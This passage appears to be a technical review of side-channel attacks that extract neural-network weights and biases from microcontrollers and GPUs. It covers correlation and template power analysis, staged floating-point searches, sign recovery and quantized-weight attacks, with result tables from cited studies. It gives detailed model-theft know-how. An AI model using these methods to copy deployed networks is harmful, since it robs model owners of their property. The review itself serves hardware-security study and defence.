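Testing all 4.3 billion possible weights against thousands of traces would take far too long. Joud and colleagues start with a coarse search over the whole range and then zoom in, ignoring the sign until later. With the settings they used in simulation, the search works as follows:

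1. List every combination of the eight exponent bits and the top eight mantissa bits, with the other mantissa bits set to zero. Of these 65,536 values, keep those between 0 and 5, which leaves about 33,000.
2. For each candidate, calculate the product with every known input, take the Hamming weight of all 32 bits, and correlate it with the traces. Keep the five best candidates.
3. Around each of the five, test evenly spaced values in an interval 0.05 wide, and again keep the five best overall.
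4. Repeat with intervals 0.001 wide, then 0.00002 wide.

Like the seven-bit search, the first list has the same relative precision for small and large weights, but the later intervals have a fixed width. For a weight between 0.5 and 1, the last interval contains about 336 floating-point numbers, so a few hundred evenly spaced guesses are enough to reach the format's full precision. For a weight near 0.001, an interval of the same width contains about 170,000.

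Joud and colleagues first tested the search on simulated traces. They generated 5,000 random positive weights, with 1,000 traces for each, and added Gaussian noise to the Hamming weight of the product. The table shows the percentage of weights recovered to within a given error.

| Noise variance | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 81.8 | 77.1 |
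| 1 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| 25 | 99.2 | 97.0 | 91.6 | 78.0 | 73.2 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 69.6 | 62.4 |

If the product's bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, their Hamming weight has a variance of 8. The correlation for the true weight would then be about 0.97 in the first row and 0.27 in the last. Floating-point numbers above 0.125 are more than 10⁻⁸ apart, so for weights of that size the last column includes only exact recoveries.

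Halving the noise variance from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference, which suggests that the remaining failures come from the search rather than the noise. The search keeps only five candidates in each round, and if none of them is close enough to the true weight, the later, narrower intervals will miss it.

On the chip, the researchers used 3,000 averaged traces for each of two test programs. The first did a single multiplication with the weight 0.793281, which the attack recovered with an error of 4.09 × 10⁻⁸. The second did two multiplications, with the weights 0.793281 and 0.33147, which the attack recovered with errors of 1.87 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.27 × 10⁻⁸ respectively.

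Those last two errors equal the rounding errors from storing the two decimal numbers in 32 bits, so the attack had found every stored bit. In the first program, it missed the stored value by one unit in the last place (ULP), the smallest possible error. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, lists the attack's precision as eight bits, but that describes only the mantissa bits in the attack's first round.

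### From one product to a running total

In a real neuron, the processor adds each product to the partial sum before storing anything, so the attacker has to predict the partial sum. The first stored value is w₀x₀, which gives w₀ as before. The second is w₀x₀ + w₁x₁, in which only w₁ is still unknown. Horváth and colleagues note that recovering n weights in order, with N candidates each, takes N × n tests, compared with Nⁿ for testing every combination.

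The disadvantage is that every prediction depends on the weights recovered so far, and Joud and colleagues warn that an error can snowball through the rest of the network. They tested a neuron with four positive weights on the chip. (Their paper gives the number of averaged traces as 2,000 in one place and 3,000 in another.)

| Weight | Error | Error in ULPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.366193 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
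| 0.908208 | 3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| 0.522848 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.00123456 | 4.21 × 10⁻⁸ | about 360 |

The smallest weight has the smallest absolute error but the largest relative error, about 0.003%. This may be partly because the search intervals have a fixed width, and probably also because the processor adds this weight's product last. If the total is already around 1, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, and rounding removes any finer detail in the new product. The same effect is much more severe for biases.

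### Why positive inputs hide the sign

Changing the sign of a floating-point weight changes one bit of the product. Let uᵢ be the Hamming weight of the other 31 bits of the product in trace i. If every input is positive, the two guesses predict:

- positive weight: hᵢ = uᵢ
- negative weight: hᵢ = uᵢ + 1

The second set of predictions is higher by 1 in every trace, so its average h̄ is also higher by 1. The correlation formula uses only the differences hᵢ − h̄, which are identical for the two guesses. Their scores are therefore always equal, and collecting more traces does not help.

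Using both positive and negative inputs makes it possible to tell a positive weight from a negative one. If sᵢ is 1 for a negative input and 0 for a positive one, the prediction is uᵢ + sᵢ for a positive weight and uᵢ + 1 − sᵢ for a negative weight. The difference between these predictions varies from trace to trace, but it is small. If all 32 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two sets of predictions would have a correlation of 30/32, or about 0.94. By the formula in the first section, choosing between them would take about 16 times as many traces as ruling out an unrelated guess.

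An attacker can choose negative inputs for the first layer, but every layer after a ReLU receives only zeros and positive numbers. The zeros also make some traces useless for recovering a weight, because a zero input gives a product of zero for every candidate. If a neuron outputs zero in half the traces, the attacker has half as much data on the weights that multiply its output.

### Recovering signs from the running total

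Joud and colleagues solved this problem by looking at how the partial sum changes. Suppose the first two products have magnitudes of 0.6 and 0.25. The magnitude of their sum is 0.85 if the weights have the same sign and 0.35 if they have opposite signs. These numbers have different exponents and mantissas, so the attacker can distinguish the two cases even when all the inputs are positive.

This shows only whether each weight has the same sign as the one before. Reversing every sign in the neuron reverses the sign of every partial sum but leaves the magnitudes unchanged, so two sets of signs remain possible. They can be distinguished by the output of ReLU, which passes on a given sum unchanged under one set and outputs zero under the other, so the predicted Hamming weights are very different.

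The researchers tested this in simulation, with very little noise, on 5,000 neurons, each with two to eight signed weights, no bias and 3,000 sets of positive inputs. The attack found the correct sign for 91.6% of the weights, and all the signs were correct in 78.8% of the neurons. If the errors had been spread at random, only about 65% of the neurons would have had none. The errors were evidently concentrated in certain neurons, as one would expect if one mistake leads to others.

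Among the weights with the correct sign, 79.3% were within 10⁻⁶ of the true value, so about 73% of all the weights had the correct sign and were that close. For a single multiplication at the same noise level, where the attack did not have to find the sign, 94.2% were within 10⁻⁶. The simulated neurons were also small, whereas a first-layer neuron in the MNIST network from CSI NN has 784 inputs.

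On the chip, the attack used 5,000 averaged traces to recover a neuron with weights of −0.813444, 0.0671324, 0.107843 and 0.604393. All four signs were correct, and the largest error was 2.34 × 10⁻⁷.

### Several neurons and several layers

When several neurons share an input, a single analysis finds a matching weight for each of them, at different times in the trace. If the processor computes the neurons in a known order, the attacker can assign each weight to its neuron by accepting only matches that occur later than the previous neuron's match.

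Joud and colleagues carried out three experiments of this kind on the chip:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 2 neurons | 6, all positive | Positive | 2.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.18 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One layer, 5 neurons | 20, both signs | Both signs | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Five layers, 17 neurons | 64, all positive | Positive | Not given | 6.67 × 10⁻⁶ |

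The first experiment used 3,000 traces and the second 5,000. In the second, the attack found all 20 signs, but with inputs of both signs, which is the easier case. In the five-layer network, 61 of the 64 weights were within 10⁻⁷. (The paper also says that every error was below 10⁻⁶, which contradicts its own figure for the worst one.)

The five-layer result shows that the attack can carry precise values from one layer to the next, but the network lacked most of the difficulties of a trained one. Its weights and inputs were all positive, so every sum was positive and ReLU changed nothing. The researchers chose this design because a made-up network with signed weights would probably have had too many neurons that always output zero. They did not test signed weights in a hidden layer on the chip, beyond the single neuron with four weights.

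### Why biases are harder

None of these networks had biases, which an attacker has to recover from an addition instead of a multiplication. The difficulty depends partly on when the program adds the bias. If the program starts the running total at zero and adds the bias at the end, the attacker can first recover all the weights and then calculate the weighted sum, S, for each trace. The last stored value is S + b, where only b is unknown. But if the program starts the total at b, the first stored value is b + w₀x₀, which has two unknowns, and the method does not work until the attacker has found the bias some other way.

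Even in the first case, the addition loses information. As Qaiss and colleagues explain, the processor shifts the smaller number's bits to the right until both numbers have the same exponent. It then adds them and keeps only as many bits as the format allows. The larger S is, the more bits of b the processor discards. The table shows what happens to a bias of 0.05.

| Weighted sum S | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Stored value of S + 0.05 |
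|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000012 | 1.0500000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061 | 1,000.04999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0625 | 1,000,000.0625 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 |

In the third row, any bias between about 0.031 and 0.094 gives the same stored value. In the last row, the bias disappears completely. More measurements at the same S do not recover the lost bits.

Joud and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They gave 5,000 neurons a bias each, added it after the weighted sum, and generated 5,000 traces per neuron. The attack found the correct sign for about 93% of the weights and 92% of the biases. Among those, the percentages recovered to within a given error were:

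| | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 79.8 |
| Biases | 81.7 | 56.3 | 35.8 | 19.7 | 2.6 |

Nearly one bias in five was wrong by more than 0.1, which is a larger error than many trained biases themselves.

The inputs probably explain much of this. The simulated attacker tried to cover as much of the floating-point range as possible, and that range extends to about 10³⁸, so many of the sums must have been far larger than the biases. Joud and colleagues suggested choosing inputs more carefully but did not test this.

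Inputs for recovering the bias should produce weighted sums of about the same size as the bias. Much larger sums hide the bias, while much smaller sums hardly change the stored value, which leaves little variation to correlate with. An attacker who knows the first layer's weights can choose inputs that produce sums of any size, and could try several sizes because the bias is unknown. In later layers, the attacker controls the sums only indirectly.

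### Other ways to recover biases

*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes another attack, which uses the running time of ReLU on small processors without an FPU. The time changes when the weighted sum crosses zero. With only one non-zero input, that happens where wx + b = 0, so an attacker who knows w and finds the crossing point x can calculate b = −wx. The constant-time ReLU on the Cortex-M7 blocks this attack.

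It does not necessarily hide whether ReLU has output zero, because zero and a positive number have different bits. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* used an electromagnetic probe to read the state of individual ReLUs on another Cortex-M7 board. That board ran networks with 32-bit weights, including a shortened MobileNet, using the X-Cube-AI framework. An attacker who can see when a ReLU switches can look for the same crossing point without measuring time.

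In *Power Analysis of Floating-Point Operations for Leakage Resistance Evaluation*, Nozaki and Kobara (2024) proposed one correlation method for recovering weights from multiplications and another for recovering biases from additions. They concluded that an attack must account for the structure of the floating-point format to be precise and efficient, and that methods designed for ciphers such as AES cannot be used unchanged. Their work fills the gap left by Joud and colleagues, but it is a feasibility study of individual operations and does not establish that the method can recover all the biases in a trained network.

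Researchers have also recovered weights and biases from more complex hardware. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes how electromagnetic traces and random inputs revealed them on two small Nvidia graphics processors, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The attack targeted 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker can test them all without narrowing an interval. But the shorter format loses small biases sooner, because neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are already 0.0078 apart. Qaiss and colleagues group BarraCUDA with CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a few weights.

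## One weight recovered bit for bit by a profiled attack

Fillo and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight on an Arm Cortex-M4 from a few hundred power traces. They used a profiled attack, in which the attacker first studies a device of the same type whose weights they can set. Joud and colleagues had already recovered a few weights exactly by correlation alone. Profiling also uses the absolute level of the readings, which a correlation coefficient ignores. This helps most in distinguishing a weight from values that differ from it by a factor of a power of two, such as its half or its quarter.

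### Templates

Chari, Rao and Rohatgi introduced this kind of attack in *Template Attacks* (2002). Earlier methods averaged many traces to reduce noise. Chari and colleagues instead measured the noise on a device they could program. For each possible value of the secret, they built a template that records the average trace and how individual traces scatter around it. Given a new trace, the attacker picks the value whose template makes that trace most probable.

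In *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023) used templates to recover nine 8-bit integer neural network weights in a simulation, with about 15 traces. Fillo and colleagues know of no earlier template attack on floating-point weights, which would require 4.3 billion templates at one per value.

The researchers attacked an STM32F303 microcontroller on a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a board made for power analysis. The microcontroller ran a network with the same layout that Puškáč and colleagues had used, with all biases set to zero. The weight to be recovered was the first one in the first layer, set to 1.43. For each trace, the researchers drew the first of the seven inputs at random between −1 and 1 and held the others at 0.5.

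### Sorting traces by the product

The researchers recorded 50,000 profiling traces. The board generated new random weights between −2 and 2 after every 100 traces, so the traces came from 500 different networks. The researchers knew the first weight and its input in each trace, so they calculated the exact product and sorted the traces into classes by the product's Hamming weight (HW).

Sorting by the Hamming weight of the weight itself would have been much less useful. The chip stores 1.43 as 0x3FB70A3D, which contains 19 ones, and about 347 million 32-bit patterns have 19 ones. More traces would not narrow them down, but each new input gives a new product to test the candidates against.

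Classes based on the product also make the templates reusable. A product with 15 ones should draw about the same current whichever weight and input produced it, so templates learned on random networks apply to a network with unknown weights. The model leaves out the network's other weights, which kept changing during profiling, so any effect they had on the readings became part of the measured noise.

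### From a trace to a score

The researchers reduced each trace to five readings, taken at least 20 samples apart at moments when the reading correlated strongly with the Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits) of the product. The correlations ranged from −0.74 to −0.93, so readings fell as the Hamming weight rose.

Each class has its own mean, a list of five average readings. All the classes share one covariance matrix, which records how much each reading fluctuates and how the readings fluctuate together. If a disturbance lowers two readings at once, an attacker who treats them as independent counts it twice. When Chari and colleagues treated readings separately in an attack on the cipher RC4, they confused similar keys up to 35% of the time.

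Sharing the matrix is called pooling. The attacker subtracts the class mean from each trace and estimates the matrix from what remains, using traces from all the classes with enough traces. Choudary and Kuhn found in *Efficient Template Attacks* that pooling significantly improves template attacks. It helps here because some classes are rare. For classes with fewer than 30 traces, Fillo and colleagues estimated the mean from a straight line fitted through the means of the other classes.

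To score a candidate weight ŵ on trace i, the attacker multiplies ŵ by the known input, finds the HW of the product, and compares the trace with the template for that class:

ℓᵢ(ŵ) = −½ (tᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (tᵢ − μₖ)

Here tᵢ is the list of five readings, k is the predicted HW, μₖ is the mean of that class, and Σ is the pooled covariance matrix. With one reading, the formula becomes −(t − μₖ)² / 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The score is therefore a negative squared distance between measurement and prediction. Σ extends this to five readings and gives less weight to noisy or overlapping ones.

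The attacker then adds the scores from all N traces:

L(ŵ) = ℓ₁(ŵ) + ℓ₂(ŵ) + … + ℓ_N(ŵ)

L(ŵ) is the log-likelihood, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of how probable the measurements would be if ŵ were the true weight. The attack picks the candidate with the highest L(ŵ).

One trace adds little evidence. At the first of the five moments, the noise was two to three times as large as the gap between neighbouring class means. If it is 2.5 times as large, each trace increases the right candidate's log-likelihood, relative to that of a candidate whose prediction is off by one class, by only 1 / (2 × 2.5²) = 0.08 on average.

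The measured class means lay almost on a straight line, so the linear leakage model from the first section would have described this chip well. Profiling mainly supplied the slope and offset of that line at each moment, plus the noise. Learning these may take fewer than 50,000 traces. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes "stochastic" attacks that fit a simple leakage formula and a shared noise model. They perform almost as well as template attacks with orders of magnitude fewer profiling traces.

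### Three rounds of search

Like Joud and colleagues, Fillo and colleagues narrowed the search in rounds. They used three, with a separate set of templates for each.

| Round | Bits of the product in the model | HW classes (measured directly) | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 17: sign, exponent, top 8 mantissa bits | 18 (11) | 40,001, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.0001 |
| Fine | 23: sign, exponent, top 14 mantissa bits | 24 (13) | 201 around each of six finalists, in steps of 0.000001 |
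| Exact | All 32 | 33 (16) | 22,550 individual floating-point numbers |

A slightly wrong candidate produces errors in the product's lower bits. The coarse model leaves these bits out, so it can be used to find candidates that are close to the true weight but not exact. Later rounds include more bits because their candidates are closer to the true weight.

With 1,000 attack traces, the six finalists from the coarse round were 1.4299, 0.7150, 0.3575, 0.1787, 0.0894 and −1.4300. They are close to the true weight, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and its negative.

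The fine round searched within 0.0001 of each finalist and chose 1.429996, which is 33 ULPs too low. The true value was also a candidate, at the edge of the interval. But the fine model leaves out the last nine bits of the product, so it cannot reliably distinguish candidates this close together.

The exact round covered every floating-point number within 512 ULPs of that result, 1,025 in all. It also included these numbers multiplied by powers of two from 1/1,024 to 1,024, with both signs, as long as the products lay between −2 and 2. For a value near 1.43, that leaves 11 scales and two signs, or 1,025 × 11 × 2 = 22,550 candidates. The best candidate was 0x3FB70A3D, the exact stored weight.

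The three rounds tested about 64,000 candidates in total. As in several earlier experiments, the secret was a multiple of 0.01, but this helped the attack little because the last round tested every nearby floating-point number.

### Why powers of two are hard to reject

The last mantissa bits were fairly easy to recover, though one might expect them to be the hardest. After seven traces, the true weight scored higher than all 1,024 of its neighbours in the exact round. Changing this weight by one ULP moves the product by about 0.7 to 1.4 ULPs. That usually flips the product's last bit, and a carry can flip several more. These flips raise the product's HW in some traces and lower it in others, so the predictions for a wrong weight soon stop matching the readings.

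The strongest wrong candidates were the true weight, w, divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Each gives a product with the same sign and mantissa as the true product, so only the exponent field differs. The table shows the product's exponent field for each candidate, with its Hamming weight in brackets. The shares of traces follow from a weight of 1.43 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Size of true product | Share of traces | w | w/2 | w/4 | w/16 | w/256 |
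|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.43 | 30% | 01111111 (7) | 01111110 (6) | 01111101 (6) | 01111011 (6) | 01110111 (6) |
| 0.5 to 1 | 35% | 01111110 (6) | 01111101 (6) | 01111100 (5) | 01111010 (5) | 01110110 (5) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 17% | 01111101 (6) | 01111100 (5) | 01111011 (6) | 01111001 (5) | 01110101 (5) |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 9% | 01111100 (5) | 01111011 (6) | 01111010 (5) | 01111000 (4) | 01110100 (4) |
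| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 4% | 01111011 (6) | 01111010 (5) | 01111001 (5) | 01110111 (6) | 01110011 (5) |

No candidate in the table is off by more than one bit out of 32. The prediction for w/2 is exactly right in the second row, which covers over a third of the traces.

The predictions for w/256 are too low by one in every row. Dividing by 256 subtracts 8 from the exponent field. Every field from 120 to 127 has the bit worth 8 set, so the subtraction clears only that bit and lowers the HW by one. This happens for every product larger than 1/128, or about 99.5% of the traces.

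CPA with these inputs could hardly distinguish w/256 from w, because the correlation coefficient ignores constant differences and the two sets of predictions have a correlation above 0.999. Templates can distinguish them because they include the absolute reading expected for each class. If w/256 loses 0.08 per trace, the true weight's lead after N traces averages 0.08N, with a standard deviation of 0.4√N, so it takes about 135 traces to be 99% sure that the lead is positive. This estimate uses only one of the five readings, but it is of the same order as the measured results.

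To measure the success rate, Fillo and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random selections from 5,000 attack traces and counted only bit-exact recoveries.

| Attack traces | 38 | 73 | 138 | 171 | 263 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64% | 88% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

A real attacker records traces in sequence, and the attack did worse when it used these traces in their original order. It kept returning w/256 until it had used 446 of them. Fillo and colleagues describe this order as harder than average, but all 100 random selections succeeded with 263 traces, so bad luck seems an unlikely explanation. A slow drift in the readings, for example from a change in temperature, would explain it better, because it would shift the absolute level, which is almost the only thing that separates w from w/256.

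An attacker could probably reduce this problem by choosing inputs of widely different sizes. For products between 1/32,768 and 1/128, w and w/256 predict the same HW. Mixing such products with larger ones would make the difference between the two predictions vary from trace to trace, which even CPA could detect.

### One weight on one board

The experiment recovered a single value, and many trained weights are far smaller than 1.43. The first two rounds use steps of fixed width, so for a weight near 0.001, the closest candidate in the fine round can be about 4,300 ULPs away, while the exact round searches only 512 ULPs to either side. The attack might still succeed if the fine round selected 1,024 times the true weight, because the exact round would then divide by 1,024. Fillo and colleagues did not test this.

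The first weight of the first layer is also the easiest to target, because the attacker chooses its input directly and its multiplication is the first in the run. The firmware signaled the measuring equipment just before the run started, so the multiplication fell in the same short stretch of every trace. For other weights, the attacker would have to find where their multiplications occur in the traces. The researchers name deeper layers as the next step.

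The program did not use the chip's floating-point unit because the researchers kept the ChipWhisperer's default compiler setting, "soft", which makes GCC replace floating-point operations with calls to library routines. The five chosen readings span about 55 clock cycles. The floating-point unit is much faster, so it might offer fewer useful moments to measure. Joud and colleagues faced the harder case of code that uses the floating-point unit, and used thousands of averaged traces. Fillo and colleagues did not report running CPA on their own traces, so it is unclear how many traces profiling saved.

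The researchers profiled and attacked the same physical board, reprogramming it between the two phases. An attacker would normally have to profile a different board from the target. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) found that using one device for both phases can overstate an attack's efficiency by a factor of ten. They also cite a template attack on a wireless keyboard that always worked on the keyboard used for profiling but only 28% of the time on another.

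Results for this chip are more encouraging for attackers. In *MIDSCAN*, Grootjen, Liu and Buhan compared 14 ChipWhisperer-Lite boards with the same STM32F303 and found very little difference between them. They trained three neural networks to recognize an AES key byte from traces of one board. Two of the networks recovered the byte from a single trace on the other boards, and the third needed at most about 75 extra traces.

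Those AES results may not carry over to floating-point weights, because a wrong AES key predicts quite different data, while w/256 predicts almost the same data at a slightly different level. Choudary and Kuhn (2014), in *Template Attacks on Different Devices*, found that their four 8-bit boards differed mainly by a constant offset in the current. Measuring the same board again later also produced an offset, and template attacks then did as badly as on a different board, or worse. On the Cortex-M4, an offset about as large as the gap between two classes could make w/256 fit better than the true weight, no matter how many traces the attacker collected.

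## 8-bit integer weights in software

An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an attacker can test them all without the staged searches of the previous sections, and the exact weight is always among the candidates. The attack can still require many traces. Batina and colleagues needed about 50,000 to attack a network with 8-bit weights on the Cortex-M3, compared with a few hundred for a floating-point weight on the same chip, mainly because different integer weights can give almost the same predicted Hamming weights (HW).

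### How quantization works

Quantization replaces real numbers with small integers. The usual rule is:

real value ≈ scale × (stored integer − zero point)

The scale is the step between neighbouring values, and the zero point is the integer that represents 0. With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.73 becomes 73 and a weight of −0.2 becomes −20. Weights often have a zero point of 0, but inputs that are never negative usually have a different one so that they can use the full 8-bit range. For pixels between 0 and 1, a scale of 1/255 and a zero point of −128 turn 0 into −128 and 1 into 127.

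A neuron can then do nearly all its work in integers:

weighted sum ≈ (weight scale × input scale) × Σ weight integer × (input integer − input zero point)

Each product needs up to 16 bits, and a sum of several hundred products needs more, so the program keeps the partial sum in a 32-bit accumulator. At the end it adds the bias, multiplies the total by a fixed factor, and rounds the result back to 8 bits for the next layer. The networks in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) run on a microcontroller and compute their layers this way.

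The loss of accuracy can be very small. *CMSIS-NN* (2018), which describes Arm's library of neural network routines for Cortex-M processors, reports that quantization lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 79.9%.

An attacker can recover a weight's integer without the scale, but needs the rescaling factor to calculate the next layer's inputs. The attacker also has to know how the program handles the zero point, because this changes the products and their Hamming weights. Some programs subtract the zero point from each input before multiplying, while others multiply the raw integers and correct the total through the bias.

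The limit of 256 candidates does not apply to biases, which programs usually store as 32-bit integers to match the accumulator. However, integer addition loses no information unless the total overflows, whereas floating-point addition can lose the last bits of a bias when the weighted sum is large.

### Why a weight and its double look alike

In the first section's worked example, CPA could not distinguish weights of 3 and 6, because doubling a positive integer leaves its HW unchanged.

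Negative products differ slightly. In two's complement, a chip forms −p by flipping every bit of p − 1, so in an n-bit register:

HW(−p) = n − HW(p − 1)

Subtracting 1 from p turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and any zeros below it into 1s. If p ends in t zeros, then HW(p − 1) = HW(p) − 1 + t, which gives:

HW(−p) = n + 1 − HW(p) − t

Doubling p leaves HW(p) unchanged and raises t by one, so the HW of −2p is one less than that of −p. The table shows the products in a 32-bit register, with the HW after each arrow.

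| Input | Weight 3 | Weight 6 | Weight −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 → 4 | 30 → 4 | −15 → 29 |
| 11 | 33 → 2 | 66 → 2 | −33 → 31 |
| 20 | 60 → 4 | 120 → 4 | −60 → 27 |
| −5 | −15 → 29 | −30 → 28 | 15 → 4 |
| −11 | −33 → 31 | −66 → 30 | 33 → 2 |
| −20 | −60 → 27 | −120 → 26 | 60 → 4 |

That single bit helps CPA very little. If the inputs are spread evenly from −128 to 127, the predictions for weights 3 and 6 have a correlation of about 0.99999. When the predictions for the correct weight have a correlation of 0.1 with the traces, CPA needs about 200 million traces to tell 3 from 6, according to the corrected formula from the first section.

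Most weights have such a rival. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the problem in 191 of the 256 possible values. This matches the number of non-zero weights whose half or double is also an 8-bit integer, which are the 127 non-zero even numbers and the 64 odd numbers from −63 to 63. The exceptions are the odd numbers outside that range and zero. Zero has a different problem, because its product never varies and there is nothing to correlate.

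Qaiss and colleagues found a similar effect in floating-point networks for the first weight of each neuron. They compared the true weight with the strongest incorrect candidate that differed from it only in the exponent. In the four layers they examined, the HWs of the two weights' products differed by exactly one bit in 61% to 92% of cases and were equal in nearly all the others.

### Using the partial sum

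Ding and colleagues recommend attacking the partial sum instead of the separate products. Suppose the first input is 5 and the second product is 14. The partial sum is 15 + 14 = 29 if the first weight is 3, and 30 + 14 = 44 if it is 6. In binary these are 11101 and 101100, with Hamming weights of 4 and 3, so the Hamming weight now distinguishes the two candidates.

This works immediately if the attacker already knows the second weight. If both are unknown, the attacker still can't distinguish the pair (3, 2) from (6, 4), because doubling both weights doubles every partial sum. The attacker then has to carry more than one set of candidates forward until reaching a weight that rules out one of the versions. A weight of 100 rules out doubling, since 200 does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer, and an odd weight rules out halving. Many programs give each neuron or filter its own scale, chosen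 so that its largest weight is close to 127 or −127, in which case doubling always pushes at least one weight out of range.

The same obstacle appears in parallel hardware. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) could not identify a first weight of 120 with 100,000 traces.

### Why the sign is easier to find

With only positive inputs, CPA can find the sign of an integer weight from its product, unlike that of a floating-point weight. This is because reversing an integer weight's sign changes the HW by an amount that varies from trace to trace. By the second formula above, HW(−p) falls when HW(p) rises, so the predictions for 3 and −3 tend to move in opposite directions. An attacker who knows whether more 1 bits raise or lower the readings can tell the two weights apart by the sign of the correlation.

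Inputs of both signs make the effect much stronger but the weight's size harder to find. For a weight of 3, the predicted HW averages about 4 for positive products and 28 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 within each group. Every other positive weight splits the traces into the same two groups, so the predictions for two positive weights typically have a correlation of 0.97 or more, even if the weights are not multiples of each other. The attacker learns the sign quickly but then has to separate the correct weight from up to 127 others with similar predictions.

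### CSI NN's attack on a convolutional network

Batina and colleagues attacked the image classifier from the CMSIS-NN paper, using the same electromagnetic setup as in their floating-point experiments. The network has three convolutional layers, three pooling layers and one fully connected layer. It classifies small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A pooling layer has no weights and, in this network, keeps the largest value in each small area.

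Batina and colleagues first targeted each product in the wide integer variable where the program held it. They also targeted the product after conversion to 8 bits, which is possible only if the program converts each product separately instead of converting only the finished sum. The table compares their approximate results with the basic formula from the first section, which assumes that wrong guesses have no correlation with the traces.

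| Target | Correlation | Traces needed | Basic formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide product | 0.1 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 18 |
| 8-bit result | 0.34 | 10,000 | 220 | 45 |

Close rivals can account for the gap. Under the corrected formula, the measured trace counts correspond to a correlation c between the rivals' predictions and the correct ones of about 0.945 for the wide product and 0.976 for the 8-bit result. Rivals this close would be normal for a wide product if the inputs had both signs. With c = 0.97, the formula gives about 92,000 traces, the same order of magnitude as the experiment.

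In the 8-bit result, neighbouring weights are hard to separate because the conversion drops the low bits of the product. For example, if the program drops seven bits, weights of 100 and 101 both give 15 for an input of 20. This explanation is an inference, since Batina and colleagues do not identify the strongest wrong candidates.

They also counted a weight as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value. If the scale was 1/128, or about 0.0078, this allowed an error of one step in either direction. Finding the exact integer could take more traces.

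The recovered network had an accuracy of 78.11%, compared with 78.47% for the original. The difference of 0.36 percentage points is about as large as the accuracy lost to quantization in the CMSIS-NN paper. It also means that the copy was not exact, since integer arithmetic is deterministic and a network with every integer correct would have had identical accuracy.

*BlackJack* (2023) repeated the CSI NN method with far fewer traces, measuring power instead of electromagnetic emissions on a ChipWhisperer-Nano board. The network had 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs, and its weights were fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied scale. The attack recovered every weight exactly with 100 traces, which the paper attributes to the fixed-point arithmetic and the lower noise of power measurements. The first explanation is doubtful, because the CSI NN experiment used 50,000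 traces. Low noise matters more, because even the basic formula requires a correlation of nearly 0.5 for 100 traces to be enough. To recover every weight exactly, the attack must also have somehow distinguished weights from their doubles.

### A simulated attack on OpenVINO networks

In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) studied 8-bit networks prepared with OpenVINO, an open-source toolkit for running neural networks on small devices and other hardware. They simulated their attack, generating all the traces on a computer, and used preliminary measurements on several boards to choose realistic settings.

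They used a "stochastic" leakage model, in which each bit has its own effect on the reading:

L(v) = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + ε

Here v₀, v₁ and so on are the bits of the product, the α values are their coefficients, and ε is random noise with a variance of 0.5. If every coefficient is 1, the formula reduces to the Hamming weight plus noise. Jap and colleagues drew the coefficients at random around an average of 1, with a variance of either 0.09 or 1. With the larger variance, about one bit in six has a negative coefficient, so a 1 in that position lowers the reading. (One passage gives the average as 0, but an attack based on Hamming weight would then have had little chance of success.)

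For each weight, the attack tested all 256 candidates against 100,000 simulated traces. If several candidates tied for the highest correlation, it chose the one whose total predicted leakage was closest to the total of the readings. This rule can distinguish 3 from 6 when some products are negative, but it requires predictions and readings in the same units, so a real attacker would have to calibrate them first.

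To recover a bias, the attack targeted the addition that follows the multiplications, assuming the attacker already knew the layer's weights. Jap and colleagues simulated 250 attacks on weights and 250 on biases in each of three scenarios. They then simulated the recovery of GoogleNet v1, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label the network ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label it ranks in the first five.

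| | Similar bits, HW model | Very different bits, HW model | Very different bits, coefficients known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights exactly right | 80.7% | 33.5% | 46.7% |
| Average weight error | 1.86 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Biases exactly right | 29.6% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Average bias error | 0.19 | 26,014.7 | 0 |
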